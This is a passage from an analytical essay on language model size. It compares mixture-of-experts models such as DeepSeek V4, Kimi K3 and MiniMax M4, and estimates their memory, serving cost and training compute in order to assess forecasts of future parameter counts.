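These families don't prove that size is irrelevant. Their networks were already very large, and may have had spare capacity or partly learned skills that further training brought out. Later models in each family also wrote longer reasoning before they answered, so some of the gain came from extra computation per question. The developers reported the scores themselves, and the training data may have included public test problems. The models may also have lost abilities that these few benchmarks don't measure.

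Comparing models from the same generation shows more clearly what size contributes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, which DeepSeek trained on nearly the same amount of text, has 284 billion. Flash did worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. It came close to Pro on reasoning when it could reason for longer. On agent tasks, it matched Pro on several tests but fell behind on the hardest ones. More complex skills may therefore need more parameters, though a failure on a long task could also come from missing knowledge.

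Better methods can still outweigh a large difference in size. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks despite having less than half as many parameters. It had also trained on 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as the original V3. Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a base model that used 8 or 16 billion parameters per token and performed about as well as V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion.

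K2-Horizon, which is not a Kimi model despite its name, has a similar profile to V4-Flash. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the 375-billion-parameter model came first or second among the open models compared on most tests of coding and agent work. Another open model scored far higher on a test of factual knowledge. MiniMax M4 is more than seven times as large as K2-Horizon, but Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ranked it only 15th of 45 systems, as Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) reported.

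### Memory and bandwidth

A company that runs a model has to keep all its parameters in fast memory, or close to it. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times \frac{4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. Real files are somewhat larger, because 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its 4-bit version should take up 550 gigabytes. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the actual size as 626 gigabytes, compared with 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits.

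A leading AI chip has about 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so five would be barely enough to hold Kimi K3's parameters. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to i-SCOOP. A service needs the additional chips to answer many people at once and to store the cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token it has processed.

Memory also has to be fast. For each new token, the chips must read every active parameter. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. If one chip could hold the whole model and read 8 terabytes a second, it could produce at most 154 tokens a second for one user. With a dense model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the same chip would have to read 1.4 terabytes per token, which would limit it to fewer than six tokens a second.

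Processing many users' tokens together spreads the cost of reading, because a chip can read an expert once and apply it to several tokens. But different tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random among Kimi K3's 896 experts, the share of experts that at least one of $n$ tokens needs would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{16}{896}\right)^n$$

The share of experts read is 1.8% for one token, 68% for 64 tokens and 99% for 256. With 64 tokens, the chips read about 38 times as many experts as for one, so reading per token falls by only 40%. Larger groups save much more per token because the chips are already reading almost all the experts. A big sparse model therefore needs many simultaneous users to run efficiently.

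*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that a real server produced 88.6 tokens a second for a single user. With 64 users, the server produced 1,327 a second in total, 15 times as many, but each user received only about 21.

Long inputs make the memory shortage worse, because the cache grows with every token. For a million-token input, V4-Pro needs only a tenth as much cache as V3.2, though its network is more than twice as large. Such savings leave more memory for parameters.

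MiniMax, a Shanghai company, designed M4 around the same shortage. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), the company called high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, its biggest constraint. Its engineers cut the cache to a quarter of its former size and moved most of it to ordinary solid-state drives. In MiniMax's own test, M4 on a Huawei chip produced three times as many tokens as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on an Nvidia chip with twice the memory. Both the models and the chips differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, it suggests that a memory shortage need not keep models small, since MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters.

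### The cost of a token

Suppose an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory rents for $4 an hour and performs $2 \times 10^{15}$ useful operations a second. At two operations per active parameter, a million tokens from Kimi K3 would need

$$2 \times 104 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{6} = 2.08 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

This takes 104 seconds and costs about 12 cents. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 47 minutes and cost $3.11, or 27 times as much.

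The total number of parameters affects the cost when the service isn't busy. Storing Kimi K3 with some room for its cache takes six of these accelerators, which together cost $24 an hour. If they serve a single user at 100 tokens a second, they produce 360,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $67. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would fit on one accelerator and cost $11 per million tokens at the same speed. When enough people use both models to keep the chips fully occupied, the cost of each falls to 12 cents per million tokens. Real costs are higher because these figures leave out delays from reading memory and the work of handling long inputs.

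Published prices fit this pattern loosely. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, while Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $2.10. M4 costs 48% more and has 2.7 times as many total parameters, but only 35% more active ones. Each company sets its own profit margin, so one pair of prices is weak evidence.

The sizes of closed models are even harder to infer from prices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, 13 times the price of M4. Anthropic had charged $50 for Fable 5.1. It may have lowered the price because it made the model smaller, found cheaper ways to run it, or accepted a lower margin.

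### Training computation and text

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took

$$6 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \times 33 \times 10^{12} \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. TMTPost gives GPT-4's training computation as about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, so DeepSeek trained a model of similar total size with less than half as much. If all of V4-Pro's parameters had been active, training would have taken $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 33 times as many.

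Mistral's models show how a smaller company can use this saving. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives Large 3's size as 675 billion total parameters, with 41 billion active. Large 4 has about 50% more total parameters but only 20% more active ones. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training Large 4 from scratch took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips.

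The supply of text has not kept pace with total parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025). DeepSeek used slightly less text for V4-Pro, a larger model, or about 21 tokens per total parameter. At that ratio, Kimi K3 would need 58 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 206 trillion.

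Nobody has shown that this ratio is right for a sparse model. V4-Pro trained on 673 tokens per active parameter, far more than Hoffmann's optimum. But unless developers find more text, extra experts will eventually have little to store. Reinforcement learning supplies new practice problems without new text, but as the experiments with adapters showed, each grade carries very little information.

### The growth argument and the record

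A general model does not have to get larger with each new skill. If it did, a family with a fixed parameter count could gain abilities only by losing others. The DeepSeek and Kimi families improved greatly in mathematics and programming while their parameter counts stayed nearly fixed, and Kimi gained image understanding with very few added parameters. If Epoch was right about GPT-4o, a leading model also became several times smaller while improving on most tests.

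A weaker prediction is that developers will build larger models whenever they can afford to, because larger models do better. This fits the years up to 2023 and the period since mid-2025. Kimi K3 is 2.7 times as large as K2, an increase Moonshot evidently thought worthwhile. It came close to the leading closed models on a set of hard science questions, scoring 93.5% against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot also changed the architecture, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, so the gain from size alone is unknown.

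The argument holds up best for knowledge. V4-Flash and K2-Horizon are both weaker on facts than on skills, as expected from the measurements of storage. Total parameters have also grown much more than active ones. Developers may have chosen this mainly because it was cheap, but in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments it was also the kind of growth that most improved factual knowledge.

### What forecasts of size assume

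Epoch AI did not expect models to keep shrinking after 2024, because some of the causes could happen only once. For example, once developers had adopted Hoffmann's advice, it gave them no further reason to make models smaller. Leading models have since returned to trillions of parameters, which supports this expectation.

TMTPost's forecast concerns the cost of a model with 10 trillion parameters. It assumes that a tenth of them are active and that the developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, which gives

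$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about four times the estimate for GPT-4. Both assumptions look doubtful. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, and V4-Pro trained on more than twice as much text. With Kimi K3's share and V4-Pro's text, the total would be about $7.4 \times 10^{25}$. The result is similar only because the two changes nearly cancel out. With a tenth of the parameters active and 33 trillion tokens, it would be $2 \times 10^{26}$.

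Extending a trend is no more reliable, because the result depends on which models you compare. Kimi K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 had a year earlier, and at that rate a Kimi model would reach about 20 trillion parameters in mid-2028. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total size doubled about every 18 months, which would give roughly 7 trillion by the same date. The number of active parameters fell over those six years, from 175 billion to 104 billion.

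The releases since October 2026 don't make clear which rate to use. The largest with a published size, MiniMax M4, is slightly smaller than Kimi K3, which came out almost five months earlier. A model with 10 trillion 4-bit parameters would need 5 terabytes of fast memory, or 18 of the accelerators in the cost example, not counting its cache. Anyone forecasting a model of that size has to assume that developers can either get enough fast memory or keep most of the experts in slower storage.
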